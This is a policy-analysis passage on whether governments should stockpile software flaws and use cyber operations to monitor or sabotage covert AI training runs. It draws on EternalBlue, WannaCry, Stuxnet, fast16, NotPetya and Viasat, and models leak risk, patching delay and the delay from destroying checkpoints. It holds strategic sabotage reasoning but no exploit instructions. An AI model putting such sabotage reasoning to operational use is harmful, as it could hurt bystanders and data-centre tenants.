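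Exploit development could be quick even before AI. Ablon and Bogart found that the median time from finding a flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days, and that nearly a third of exploits took a week or less. They concluded that any serious attacker could probably get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. Aitel and Tait's estimate that an agency needs two years to make full use of a flaw is consistent with these findings, because besides having a working exploit, the agency has to reach the target, avoid detection and collect something useful.

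Even a development time of 22 days could be too slow for monitoring covert AI training, since a banned run may take only 12 days. AI may have cut the development time since 2017, but the agency would first have to learn what software the site runs and get a copy to search for vulnerabilities. That may be easy for a common operating system but very hard for a program that a Chinese laboratory wrote for its own use.

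A government that is secretly training a powerful AI model probably has good models already, and could also use them to check the site's software for vulnerabilities before it turns the machines on. It would have fewer programs to check than an agency that has to prepare for every possible target. An agency that had disclosed its whole stockpile of vulnerabilities might then not find a new one in time.

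The value of stockpiling flaws, rather than finding them on demand, also depends on how many the software contains. If it contains a great many, others are less likely to find the ones an agency keeps secret, but the agency has less need for a stockpile because it can easily find replacements. If only a few remain, a stockpile is more useful because its flaws are hard to replace, but others are more likely to find them. Well-maintained software may be moving from the first situation to the second as its makers fix the flaws that AI models find. In the meantime, an agency has little reason to keep large numbers of flaws secret in products that American companies use. It has a better case for keeping a small reserve in products used mainly by its targets.

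### Does spying need zero-days?

Ablon and Bogart write that many, and perhaps most, offensive operations rely on flaws that are already public. Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026), compared with the thousands of flaws that people disclose every month. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that every flaw in that count now has a fix, so the count leaves out any zero-days that are still secret.

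AI may make public flaws more useful for monitoring. If an agency can turn a newly published fix into an exploit within hours, it can try to get into a site before the staff install the update. It would not have to hide the flaw from the software's maker, and the public would be no worse off. Sites cut off from the internet may be slow to update, because someone has to carry each update in by hand, but the agency could not reach them over the internet either.

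But known flaws work best against careless targets. Content management systems, which run websites, accounted for nearly a third of the 495 exploited flaws that VulnCheck counted in the first half of 2026, according to CyberScoop. A hidden training cluster doesn't need a website, but its suppliers and building contractors probably have them. A known flaw could therefore be enough to steal their purchase records, while a zero-day might be needed to read test results inside the cluster.

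### A review process built for fewer flaws

In September 2026, Healey and Daniel called for changes to the American process, which Daniel had defended after Heartbleed. The security company Rapid7 has also called for updates to the process.

One difficulty is the number of flaws. The government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process in fiscal year 2023. If the NSA's own models found 1,000 a year that were worth considering, the secretariat would need to send out about four every working day, and officials at ten departments and agencies would have five days to assess each one. They would probably have to sort flaws by product and disclose most automatically, which is close to what Aitel and Tait recommended in 2016.

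The yearly review may also be too slow. If 5.7% of secret flaws are rediscovered each year, a flaw has an even chance of being found by someone else within almost twelve years. At 60% a year, that falls to nine months, so a typical flaw would be found before the board reviewed it again. The board could instead set a date after which each flaw can no longer be kept secret, and make the agency argue for an extension.

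The White House has so far put more visible effort into fixing flaws. In July 2026 it launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to centralise the work of identifying and repairing flaws that AI discovers (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Experts said the government's promises were overblown, although the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

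A clearinghouse also holds details of unfixed flaws, which would be valuable to any intelligence agency, including the NSA. If the NSA can use what companies report, they may hold back their reports, and the United States would find it harder to object to China's rule that companies report flaws to the state within two days.

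## What damage followed when government exploits leaked?

A government can lose control of a secret vulnerability even if nobody else discovers it. Someone can steal the exploit and publish it, a target can copy it after an agency uses it, or an employee can sell it. American agencies and their suppliers have probably lost exploits in all three ways. In the best-known case, North Korea used a stolen NSA tool to lock computers around the world, including many in English hospitals.

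### How EternalBlue leaked

The tool, called EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Microsoft Windows shares files over a network. It let an intruder take over a computer without tricking anyone into opening a file. In a 2019 *New York Times* article that also ran in the NZ Herald, three former NSA operators said that analysts had spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing the exploit. Early versions crashed so many computers that staff called it EternalBluescreen, but it later became reliable, and the agency used it widely for intelligence and counter-terrorism.

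The NSA kept the flaw secret for more than five years, and former employees said it never seriously considered telling Microsoft. President Obama's policy of disclosure by default took effect during those years. Schneier on Security's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* points out that the secrecy also left the United States exposed, because many of its national security and infrastructure systems ran the vulnerable software.

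In August 2016, the Shadow Brokers published their first batch of tools, which included the firewall exploits. Nobody has publicly established who they are or how they got the tools. The NSA knew about the theft and warned Microsoft before the group released its Windows tools. The *Times* puts the warning a month before the 2017 releases began, but it was probably earlier, because Microsoft already had a finished fix on March 14, a month before the group published EternalBlue on April 14. A program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread on May 12, four weeks after the release and 59 days after the fix.

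### What WannaCry did

WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help. It locked the files on each computer and demanded payment in bitcoin. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, says WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, while Fortune (2017) reported at least 150 countries. The worm would probably have spread further if a security researcher had not found a way to switch it off that evening.

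The audit covers only the National Health Service (NHS) in England. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked computers at 34 of those 80. The other 46 had different problems, often because they shut down email and other systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 603 other organisations, nearly all GP practices. Hospitals in five areas had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at more than 19,000, based on how many follow-up appointments normally result from first ones.

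The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) put the cost of the attack to the NHS at £92 million, but this figure rests mostly on assumptions because nobody had collected cost data systematically. The department assumed that the attack disrupted 1% of a week's care, worth £19 million. It then estimated the IT work each organisation would have needed, which came to £73 million in total, nearly all of it after the attack.

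Hospital records suggest that WannaCry had a limited effect on NHS care overall. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found no significant change in total activity across all trusts during the week of the attack, but daily admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6%.

Other groups kept using EternalBlue after WannaCry. Russia used it the following month in the NotPetya attack, and criminals later added it to ordinary malware. Allentown, Pennsylvania, spent about $1 million recovering from one such attack in 2018, plus $420,000 a year on new defences. But some reports may have blamed EternalBlue too readily. The *Times* said it had helped ransomware spread through Baltimore's city computers in May 2019. Krebs on Security (2019) reported an analysis that found no trace of the exploit in the ransomware itself,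 though the intruders could have used it separately.

### How a target can copy an exploit

When an agency uses an exploit over a network, it sends the target a copy. A target that records its network traffic or catches the intruder can study the copy and build its own version.

Chinese hackers appear to have done this at least twice. Both cases involve the Equation Group, the security industry's name for hackers widely believed to work for the NSA.

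*Jian*, published by the security company Check Point in 2021, describes the firmer case. By 2013, the Equation Group had a tool that gave an intruder already inside a Windows computer full control of it. The Chinese group APT31 rebuilt the tool in 2014 and used its copy from at least 2015 until Microsoft fixed the flaw it exploited in March 2017. Staff at the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin caught the copy and reported it, which suggests that APT31 had used it against an American target. Check Point found evidence that APT31 had worked from a sample of the American tool. The group might have captured the sample on a Chinese network that the Americans had entered, on a third party's network that it was also watching, or from the Americans' own servers.

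Symantec's *Buckeye* (2019) describes another group that researchers link to China. On March 31, 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers released their Windows tools, Buckeye used an Equation Group backdoor (a hidden program that lets an intruder return) against a target in Hong Kong. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Buckeye's backdoor worked on newer versions of Windows than the one that later leaked, so the group probably got it from a different source.

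Buckeye installed the backdoor with its own exploit tool, which relied on two zero-days. Two of the leaked Equation Group tools also used one of these flaws, which Microsoft fixed in the same update that stopped EternalBlue. Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the American tools from captured network traffic, and considers theft from a server or a leak by an insider less likely but possible.

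Both groups were already using these flaws in 2016, when Aitel and Tait wrote that they saw no clear evidence of Russia and China using the same zero-days as American agencies. Evidence of this use came out only years later. In these two cases, telling Microsoft about the flaws would probably have stopped Chinese hackers as well as the NSA from using them.

Exploits used to monitor covert AI training are at particular risk of being copied, because the target would be a technically capable state that expects intruders. If each operation independently had a 5% chance of giving the target a usable copy, the chance of at least one such copy after 20 operations would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

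The 5% is invented, but even one attempt to enter the Chinese site could change the decision about whether to keep a flaw in shared cluster software secret. In the earlier example, secrecy was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of hostile use stayed below 4%. An attempt could raise that chance above 4%, because China might capture the exploit and use it to copy models from American companies.

An agency could limit this danger by telling the maker about the flaw soon after using it. Once the maker released a fix, a captured copy of the exploit would work only on computers without it. Aitel and Tait object that publishing a fix helps a target find past intrusions. That matters less if the target has already captured the exploit, but the agency often won't know whether it has.

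### Insiders who leak or sell

An insider can take a whole collection of hacking tools at once. In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing thousands of documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. Joshua Schulte, a software engineer who had worked on such tools at the agency, had copied the material the year before. A jury convicted him of espionage and computer hacking in 2022. In 2024, a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for these and other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse images.

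Vault 7 did less visible damage than the Shadow Brokers' releases, probably because WikiLeaks at first held back most of the working code. Companies still had flaws to repair. Cisco found a serious flaw in more than 300 models of its network switches by studying the documents. After WannaCry, Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* cited both leaks as evidence against governments stockpiling software flaws and compared the NSA's loss to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. Microsoft wanted an international rule requiring governments to report flaws to makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them.

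Peter Williams, the Australian general manager of L3Harris Trenchant, took exploits for money. Trenchant develops exploits for the US government and some of its allies. Lawfare reports that Williams had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency.

According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker whose clients include the Russian government. The deals were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and included payments for continued support. Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge imposed an 87-month prison sentence and ordered the forfeiture of $1.3 million. The US Treasury also sanctioned the broker, according to CyberScoop.

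Williams admitted that the thefts cost Trenchant $35 million, but the harm to anyone else is unclear. A prosecutor said the tools would have let Russia into millions of devices. The department has not identified the exploits, so outsiders can't check whether anyone used them.

When a government buys an exploit, the seller's staff may still have copies, so the government's own security can't fully protect it. For example, Cimpanu (2026) reported in *Hacker wipes Romania's entire land registry database* that the maker of Graykey, a tool for unlocking phones, was suing a former employee for leaking an exploit.

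### Where did Coruna come from?

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits, also called Coruna, that several groups used in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using part of it. By summer, suspected Russian spies had hidden it on Ukrainian websites. At the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency. Google does not say who built the kit or how it spread, though it suspects a market in second-hand exploits.

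iVerify, which sells phone security, goes further. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) states in one place that the United States built the kit, and in another that it "very likely" did. iVerify's cofounder, Rocky Cole, was more careful. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) quotes Cole as calling an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet". The code contains detailed notes in fluent English. It also shares parts with Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered on its own employees' iPhones in 2023. Russian officials blamed the NSA for that campaign.

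Kaspersky (2026) later compared the code in detail and concluded that Coruna is an updated version of the Triangulation framework. It is confident that the same author wrote the exploits that attack the core of the phone's operating system, but it names no state. The link between the two campaigns is therefore fairly firm, but the link to the United States is weaker because it rests mostly on the English notes, a Russian accusation and the judgement of outside researchers. The Williams case doesn't settle whether the United States was involved, since the Justice Department hasn't identified the stolen exploits.

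Whoever built the kit, it was probably first used for careful espionage, and thieves later got hold of it. Many of their victims could have avoided being hacked by updating their phones. In January 2024, about 13 months before Google first saw the kit in use, Apple fixed the flaw that let it into newer iPhones.

### The Exchange intrusions

Monitoring can harm bystanders even if nobody steals an agency's tools. In January 2021, hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state began using zero-days in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, to read the mail of selected organisations. They installed web shells, small programs that accept commands over the internet, so they could return.

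In the last days of February, before Microsoft released fixes on March 2, the break-ins spread to servers around the world. The security company ESET counted at least ten groups using the flaws by March 10, several of which had started before the fixes came out. ESET could not rule out that some were using web shells left by others. Criminals soon began installing ransomware on unprotected servers. The British government later said more than 250,000 servers had been affected. In April, the FBI got court permission to delete web shells from hundreds of American computers whose owners had not removed them.

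It is unclear how much of this the first group caused. A researcher in Taiwan had independently found two of the flaws and reported them to Microsoft in early January. The other groups might have copied the exploit, received it from the first group, or obtained details that Microsoft had shared with security companies. After March 2, they could also learn about the flaws from the fixes.

An agency that entered three suspected AI sites and left no open backdoors would put far fewer people at risk. But it could not control what other groups did if they learned about the flaw it used, and the affected software, such as an email server or a cluster program, may have users all over the world.

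### Would earlier disclosure have prevented the damage?

WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had not installed an available fix. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent alerts about the fix in March and April 2017. Most infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. The National Audit Office says properly managed firewalls would have protected even computers without the fix.

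But 59 days is a short time for a large organisation to install a fix. Suppose that, in slow-moving organisations, 5% of computers never get a fix, and half of the others that still lack it get it every three months. After *t* months, the share still exposed is

5% + 95% × 0.5^(*t*/3).

The table applies this to different dates for Microsoft's fix.

| Date of the fix | Time before WannaCry | Computers still exposed |
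|---|---|---|
| March 2017, as happened | 2 months | 65% |
| September 2016, just after the first Shadow Brokers release | 8 months | 20% |
| May 2016, after about four years of NSA use | 12 months | 11% |
| 2012, soon after the NSA began using the flaw | 5 years | 5% |

The percentages are illustrative, but at any similar patching rate, most of the protection comes within a year. On these assumptions, the NSA could have used EternalBlue for about four years, told Microsoft in early 2016, and still protected most of the computers that were exposed a year later. A fixed limit on how long the NSA could keep a flaw would have helped even though it could not have known when the leak would come.

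North Korea might have attacked through a different flaw, though few flaws let a worm spread without human help. The NSA's experts had needed almost a year to find and exploit this one. An earlier fix would have revealed the flaw to attackers without giving them the NSA's finished tool.

Admiral Michael Rogers, who ran the NSA when the Shadow Brokers released the agency's tools, argued in 2019 that the NSA was not to blame. He asked whether Toyota would be responsible if someone fitted a pickup truck with explosives and drove it into a crowd. Tom Burt, a Microsoft vice president, replied that these exploits are "already a bomb" because governments develop them as weapons or spying tools.

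Burt is right that the comparison is poor, but the NSA has a better defence. It collected intelligence with EternalBlue for years, warned Microsoft before the tool became public, and could not make hospitals install the fix. If that intelligence prevented a major terrorist attack, keeping the flaw secret might have been worth the risk. Outsiders can't judge this because the results are secret.

No fix existed when APT31 and Buckeye began using the exploits they had copied from the United States, so even a careful company could not have installed one.

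| Case | How others got the exploit | Was there a fix when they used it? |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Theft and publication | Yes, for 59 days |
| Jian | Copying from a sample | No |
| Buckeye | Probably copying from network traffic | Not until March 2017 |
| Williams | Sale by an insider | Not public |
| Coruna | Unclear | Yes, for the flaws with known fixes |
| Exchange | Unclear | Not until March 2, 2021 |

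The case for earlier disclosure is therefore clearest for Jian and Buckeye, where the public knows least about the harm. WannaCry did much more visible damage, but better patching could also have prevented much of it.

### How often do exploits escape?

Public cases are a biased sample of the exploits that governments keep. People usually hear about an exploit only if someone publishes it, uses it carelessly or ends up in court over it. An exploit that stays secret until a software update makes it useless leaves no public record. The famous cases therefore make the average exploit look more dangerous than it is.

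The true number of leaks is probably higher than the known number, however, because a state that steals an exploit and uses it carefully may never be noticed. Symantec exposed Buckeye's copying about three years after it began, and Check Point exposed APT31's after about six. The CIA's internal review of Vault 7 found that the agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it a year later. If a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, according to the review, the CIA might still not have known.

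The chance of another leak as damaging as the Shadow Brokers' is even harder to estimate, because only one leak of American exploits has led to worldwide outbreaks since the US review process took effect in 2010. If such leaks happen at random and at a constant rate, one in almost 17 years gives a 95% confidence interval of about one every three years to one every 650 years.

A single leak can also expose many flaws. The Shadow Brokers and Schulte each obtained large collections, so a risk estimate that assumes flaws leak independently understates the chance of losing them all at once. Keeping fewer flaws would limit what a thief could take. To make theft less likely, a government would also have to reduce the number of people and companies that hold copies.

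## Could cyber access stop a training run without harming others?

Cyber sabotage could probably delay a training run at an isolated site by days or weeks with little harm to anyone else. It would seldom end the project, and the damage would be hard to confine in a data centre with other customers. The evidence comes from other kinds of sabotage, because no public record shows a government disrupting another state's AI training. The closest cases are two operations against nuclear programmes, one of which became public only in 2026.

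### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet was a worm that the United States and Israel built to damage the centrifuges enriching uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. According to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), President George W. Bush had two unattractive options. He could support an Israeli air strike or rely on negotiations that might fail. Military planners offered a third option, a cyber operation meant to slow enrichment without revealing that anyone was interfering.

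In GBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), the *New York Times* reporter David Sanger says the two countries began the operation with monitoring, sending in a program that mapped the plant's electronics and reported back. They then built a replica of the plant at American national laboratories and attacked it until a centrifuge broke. This work took about two years. According to Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the developers registered internet addresses for the operation in November 2005, and a Dutch mole installed the code in Iran in autumn 2007.

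In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) worked out from IAEA inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That was between 11% and 12% of the 8,692 it had installed by then. Up to 10% of these centrifuges broke in a normal year without sabotage, but Iran lost more than that in a few months. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation, though they could not rule out bad manufacturing.

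The Cato Institute, a think tank sceptical of cyber sabotage, puts the loss at 980 centrifuges, or a fifth of the total. That total probably includes only the roughly 4,900 centrifuges that were enriching uranium in mid-2009.

### How much time did it cost Iran?

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed an Iranian bomb range from more than five years to nothing. Kaspersky gave the highest, saying the delay might have been "five years or more". Sanger reported that the US government's internal estimate was 18 months to two years, but said some outside experts did not believe it. The Belfer Center later published an estimate of "only a year or so", and the Cato Institute cites assessments that put the delay at months.

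The political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded that Stuxnet at best caused a temporary slowdown in enrichment. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose from 80 to 120 kilograms a month during the attack. Barzashka accepted that output might have grown faster without the worm, but argued that Iran may have gained overall. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, Barzashka's reasons were that Iran began to protect its plants better and that other governments relaxed because they believed the programme was in trouble.

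A rough calculation supports the lower estimates. In August 2010, about eight months after the losses, six groups of centrifuges (984 machines) were still out of use. A plant with 11% of its machines idle for eight months loses just under one month of full output. If the idle machines were a fifth of those actually enriching, the loss is about a month and a half. The longer estimates must therefore depend on something besides broken machines, such as a slower expansion of the plant.

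Dawn reported in 2011 that the institute where Albright worked had concluded in an updated assessment that Stuxnet slowed the expansion of Iran's enrichment plant but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium. Sanger says Iran also fired staff and took working centrifuges offline while it looked for the fault. Nobody can measure what those people would otherwise have achieved.

### How Stuxnet spread

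The control computers at Natanz were not connected to the internet, so Stuxnet's developers made the worm copy itself between computers and onto removable drives until someone carried it in. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010. About 60% were in Iran and about 40,000 were elsewhere. The true number was higher, because the count covered only machines that could contact the worm's servers.

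Very few of the computers Stuxnet infected suffered serious damage. It interfered with equipment only if it found a particular arrangement of industrial controllers, and it was set to expire in June 2012. But it crashed some computers outside Natanz, which led to its discovery, and their owners had to remove it.

Sanger and Symantec disagree about how the worm got out. Sanger writes that a programming mistake allowed it to escape from Natanz on an engineer's computer, that President Obama let the operation continue, and that a week later a new version destroyed 1,000 centrifuges. That order of events is hard to reconcile with the inspectors' reports, which show that the centrifuges were lost months before a security company first reported the worm in June 2010.

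Symantec instead traced 12,000 infections to five organisations that the attackers had infected directly, all with a presence in Iran. If these were suppliers to the Natanz plant, as seems likely, Stuxnet spread around the world on its way into the plant. Symantec thought the attackers might have accepted this spread to reach their target.

If Sanger is right, more careful programming would have prevented the spillover. But if Symantec is right, the spillover resulted from the plant's isolation, and an operation against a covert AI training site could spill over for the same reason, since the site would probably be isolated too.

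Stuxnet also used four flaws that Microsoft had not fixed. People other than its developers knew about at least two of them. Other malware had exploited one by November 2008, and a security magazine had published details of another in April 2009. Microsoft fixed these two only in August and September 2010, after researchers had studied the worm. Criminals then widely adopted the exploit for the first flaw. Kaspersky reported that about a quarter of its users who encountered any exploit in 2016 encountered that one.

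### Corrupting a calculation

In April 2026, the security company SentinelOne described an older sabotage program called fast16. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* quotes the company's conclusion that fast16 introduced "small but systematic errors" into precise engineering and physics calculations. The program also copied itself to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a second machine would get the same wrong answer.

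SentinelOne could only guess which calculations fast16 was meant to spoil. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* identified them as simulations of nuclear detonations. The program interfered with two commercial engineering packages, but only when someone was using them to simulate high explosives compressing a material as dense as uranium in a bomb. Its developers adapted it to as many as ten versions of the software. They seem to have known when the target's engineers changed versions, so they were probably still watching the target.

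Much else about fast16 is uncertain. A timestamp dates the surviving copy to August 2005. One of the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers leaked mentions the program, so the United States or an ally probably made it. Iran is the most likely target. Zetter Zero Day says nuclear experts are certain of this, but the expert it quotes, David Albright, does not rule out North Korea or Syria.

Nobody has shown that fast16 delayed anything. Albright thinks it made successful designs look like failures, which could have wasted the engineers' time on a problem that didn't exist. Symantec is less sure and says the false results might have looked like success, failure or nonsense.

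fast16 is the known case most similar to interference with AI training, because training is also a long calculation that people trust a computer to do correctly. But Iran's engineers relied on simulations because they could not set off a real bomb. AI developers can test a model at any point by using it, so an error large enough to matter would probably show up in the results. They might then lose time looking for the cause, as Iran's engineers may have done, but they would suspect sabotage sooner than anyone did in 2005.

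An undetected error could be worse than a detected one. Albright doubts that fast16's false figures ever reached a real weapon, because the engineers would have noticed the bad results. AI training differs because its output is the product itself. If sabotage left a model slightly unreliable but good enough to use, the monitored state might deploy it in hospitals or military systems without knowing about the defect. A government that wants to avoid harming others should therefore prefer stopping a run openly to corrupting it.

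### What sabotage would do to a training run

Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. If something fails, they go back to the latest checkpoint and lose only the work since then. They need checkpoints because large clusters break down often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, or about one every three hours, but the chips still did useful work more than 90% of the time.

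An operation that merely interrupts training would therefore achieve very little. The delay it causes has two parts, the work lost (*W*) and the time needed to restart (*R*). If the operation has a chance *p* of succeeding, then

expected delay = *p*(*W* + *R*).

The table applies this to a run that should take 90 days on 5,000 chips, with sabotage at the halfway point. It assumes that the operation succeeds and that the developer saves a checkpoint every three hours. The restart times are illustrative.

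| Effect of the operation | Work lost | Time to restart | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stops, and staff restart it | 1.5 hours | 1 day | about a day |
| Staff shut the site to search for the intruder | 1.5 hours | 2 weeks | about 2 weeks |
| Every checkpoint is gone | 45 days | 2 weeks | about 2 months |
| The chips are ruined, but a checkpoint survives | 1.5 hours | 6 months | about 6 months |
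| As above, but a second site with half as many chips takes over | 1.5 hours | 1 day | about 6 weeks |

If destroying every checkpoint would delay training by two months but has only a 30% chance of success, the expected delay is about 18 days. Even that estimate is optimistic, because a checkpoint fits on a handful of drives and a careful developer would keep a copy offline. Destroying the chips would cause the longest delay, especially in a country that has trouble buying more, but no publicly known cyber operation has destroyed a large AI cluster.

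The last row matters most for covert training. A state that expects sabotage has good reason to prepare a second hidden site, and the saboteur may not know about it. Running at half speed, the second site would take 90 days to do the remaining 45 days of work, so the run would finish 45 days late. Better algorithms could also make up for part of a long delay. If they cut the operations needed by a factor of three each year, a state that lost everything and started again six months later would need about 52 days for a run that once took 90.

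Small runs are even harder to stop. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents can reach the MIRI draft's ceiling in 12 days, so losing all the work halfway through would set the project back six days. An agency would also have to act before the run ended, because afterwards it would need to find and destroy every copy of the finished model.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, raise several of the same doubts. They note that developers can rebuild destroyed data centres, move training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground. They conclude that a state could not rely on sabotage to succeed the way it can rely on a nuclear strike to cause devastation.

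In a comment below the article, a defender of the sabotage proposal argued that even a short delay can matter once AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up. If research then ran ten times as fast as before, a two-month delay would hold back as much progress as used to take twenty months, and a rival that would otherwise have fallen far behind might keep up. The commenter expects this burst of automated research to take months, which would leave time to detect and disrupt it.

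The reply argues persuasively that time is valuable, but does little to show that sabotage would gain much of it. The commenter assumes that the project needs a great deal of computing power in one place, and suggests that states might agree to keep it there so that they can still disrupt one another. A state hiding a training run would spread its computing power out instead. It could also use its AI systems to look for the intruder and repair the software, so faster research might shorten the delay.

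The value of a delay also depends on what a government does with it. During a race, a two-month delay may let the saboteur finish its own model first. Under a treaty that bans such models, the same delay only postpones the violation unless governments can use the time for inspections, sanctions or negotiations. Stuxnet was supposed to allow time for talks with Iran, but the two sides did not reach an interim agreement until November 2013, and the Cato Institute doubts that the worm helped.

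### NotPetya and Viasat

Stuxnet's developers tried to limit its effects to one plant. The Russian military took much less care with NotPetya, which it released in Ukraine on June 27, 2017. Russian hackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a tax program many Ukrainian firms used, and sent out the malware with the program's updates. Once inside a network, NotPetya spread automatically using stolen passwords and the leaked NSA exploit EternalBlue. It demanded a ransom, but paying did not bring the files back.

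NotPetya did the most damage in Ukraine, where it hit banks, ministries, power companies and hospitals, and staff at Chernobyl had to measure radiation by hand. One senior Ukrainian official estimated that it had wiped a tenth of the country's computers. It then spread to other countries through multinational companies with offices in Ukraine, and even reached the Russian state oil company Rosneft.

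The American drug company Merck had the largest known loss, which it put at about $870 million, and had to borrow vaccine doses from a US government stockpile. FedEx lost about $400 million through its European delivery business, TNT. The French building-materials company Saint-Gobain lost about $384 million, the food company Mondelez $188 million, and the Danish shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. It could rebuild its network quickly only because one copy of some essential data survived at an office in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected.

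The White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion but never published its method. Tom Bossert, the homeland security adviser at the time, later confirmed the figure. The five losses above total about $2.1 billion, so most of the estimate comes from victims who gave no figure or from assumptions about them. Even the confirmed losses are very large for an operation aimed at one country.

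Russia could have been more selective. The security company ESET found that the hackers' hidden program in M.E.Doc could read each firm's tax number, from which they could have identified whose network they were in. Either the hackers didn't care who else was hit, or they wanted to punish anyone who did business in Ukraine.

The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, harmed bystanders without any malware spreading out of control. On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT network, which served the Ukrainian military as well as households and businesses across Europe. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines, although they kept producing electricity. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The United States, Britain and the European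 Union later blamed Russia.

| Operation | Did the malware spread by itself? | Was the damage limited to a chosen target? | Known harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 | Only within one network | Yes, to one kind of simulation | None |
| Stuxnet | Yes, between organisations | Yes, to particular industrial equipment | Tens of thousands of infected computers, some crashes |
| NotPetya | Yes, between organisations | No | Billions of dollars |
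| Viasat | No | No | Tens of thousands of customers cut off |

Stuxnet and NotPetya both spread beyond their intended targets, but Stuxnet did far less damage because it checked for its target and left almost every computer it reached working. A similar check would not have protected Viasat's civilian customers if the attackers had chosen to shut down the whole network, because soldiers and civilians depended on the same service.

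### Data centres with other customers

A covert training run in a commercial data centre raises the Viasat problem. Suppose the secret project uses a share *s* of the site's chips, and an operation shuts down the whole site. For every hour of secret computing that it stops, it also stops

(1 − *s*)/*s*

hours of other people's computing. If the project uses half the chips, one hour is lost for each hour stopped. If it uses 1,000 chips out of 20,000, or 5%, the other customers lose 19 hours.

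The length of an outage is a poor measure of how serious the harm is. A company training an image generator could resume from a checkpoint, as the secret project could, but a hospital that kept its patient records at the site might have to turn patients away. Some customers have a second site ready to take over, but the saboteur is unlikely to know which ones do. Damage to a shared power or cooling system would affect every tenant and could injure people in the building.

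An operation that affected only the project's own jobs would do much less harm. The agency would have to know which chips the project was using at that moment and be sure they were not also handling queries from the public, which requires more detailed monitoring than finding the site. Even then, the operator might shut everything down to look for the intruder, cutting off other customers.

When the training site is in a third country, sabotage also affects a host country that may have done nothing wrong. American and Chinese companies rent space in the same buildings abroad, as Shah and Feldman note, so sabotaging a Chinese project there could hurt American and local customers. A safer option is to ask the host government to inspect the site or order its owner to cut off the tenant. Sabotage is hard to justify unless that government has refused or is helping to hide the project.

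A secret military site would have few civilian users, so disrupting it would put the fewest bystanders at risk. It would also be the hardest site to enter. If the agency could get in only with a worm that spread through suppliers and contractors, the worm would put those companies and their customers at risk, much as Stuxnet did.

How the operation reaches its target therefore affects spillover at least as much as what it does there. Malware that cannot copy itself is safest, followed by malware that cannot spread beyond one network, which is how Symantec describes fast16. Delivery through a popular program's updates is especially dangerous, because it starts by infecting everyone who uses the program. A reliable check that the malware has reached its target and an expiry date both limit the damage if it escapes, but neither stops other people from copying its exploits. Telling the maker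 of the exploited software about the flaws afterwards would help with that.

Most of these precautions take time. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen discusses, argues that cyber operations involve trade-offs between speed, intensity and control. Healey replies that this underrates what states could do by hitting many systems at once or repeating their attacks. Both methods might delay an AI project for longer, but they would also put more systems at risk of accidental damage.

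The developers of Stuxnet had about two years to map the plant and test their code on a replica. If an agency learned of a 12-day training run on the fifth day, it would have a week. It could prepare tools for common AI hardware in advance, but it could not test them on a site it had not yet found.

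## How would the monitored state respond?

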